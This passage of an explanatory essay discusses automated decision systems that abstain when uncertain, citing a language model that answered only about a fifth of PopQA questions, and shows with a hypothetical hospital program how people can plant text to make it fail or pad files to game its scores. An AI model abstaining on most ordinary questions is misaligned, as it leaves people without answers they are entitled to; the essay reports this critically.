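A system that often gives no verdict is also less useful, and the answers it does give aren't necessarily good. When Zhang and colleagues set the reward for abstaining at 0, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only about 20% of the PopQA questions and still got 29% of those wrong. People who need a decision may stop consulting such a system, or configure it to guess. If the hospital's program stopped over every unusual form, the staff would soon learn to type whatever cleared the message. The hospital would then have the invented verdicts that the stops were meant to prevent, with no record of who invented them.

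### Steering a system into its gaps

A known gap also lets people stop the system deliberately. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars' rule of stopping when something was wrong was sensible, but it let anyone with a cone disable them.

At the hospital, a doctor who wants plan A to win could add a sentence about digital copies to plan B's file so that the program fails to score plan B. What he gains depends on how the program handles a missing score.

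| What the program does | What the doctor gains |
|---|---|
| Leaves only plan B blank | His rival drops off the list |
| Stops ranking all plans | He can freeze the whole budget |
| Refers plan B to the planner | He delays it, and can bury her in referrals |

The referral is probably the least bad of these, because the planner can see that the sentence is irrelevant and delete it. She can also limit the number of referrals from each department. But if the program gets thousands of files a day, she will need another program to sort the referrals, and that program will have gaps too.

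People can exploit wrong verdicts too. If the formula counts every file as a patient, the doctor can add duplicate files to his own plan and raise its score as high as he likes. This gives him more power than a gap would, because he can get the plan he wants approved instead of only blocking someone else's. But a gap is enough for anyone who benefits when nothing changes, such as a department that keeps last year's budget until the hospital agrees on a new one.
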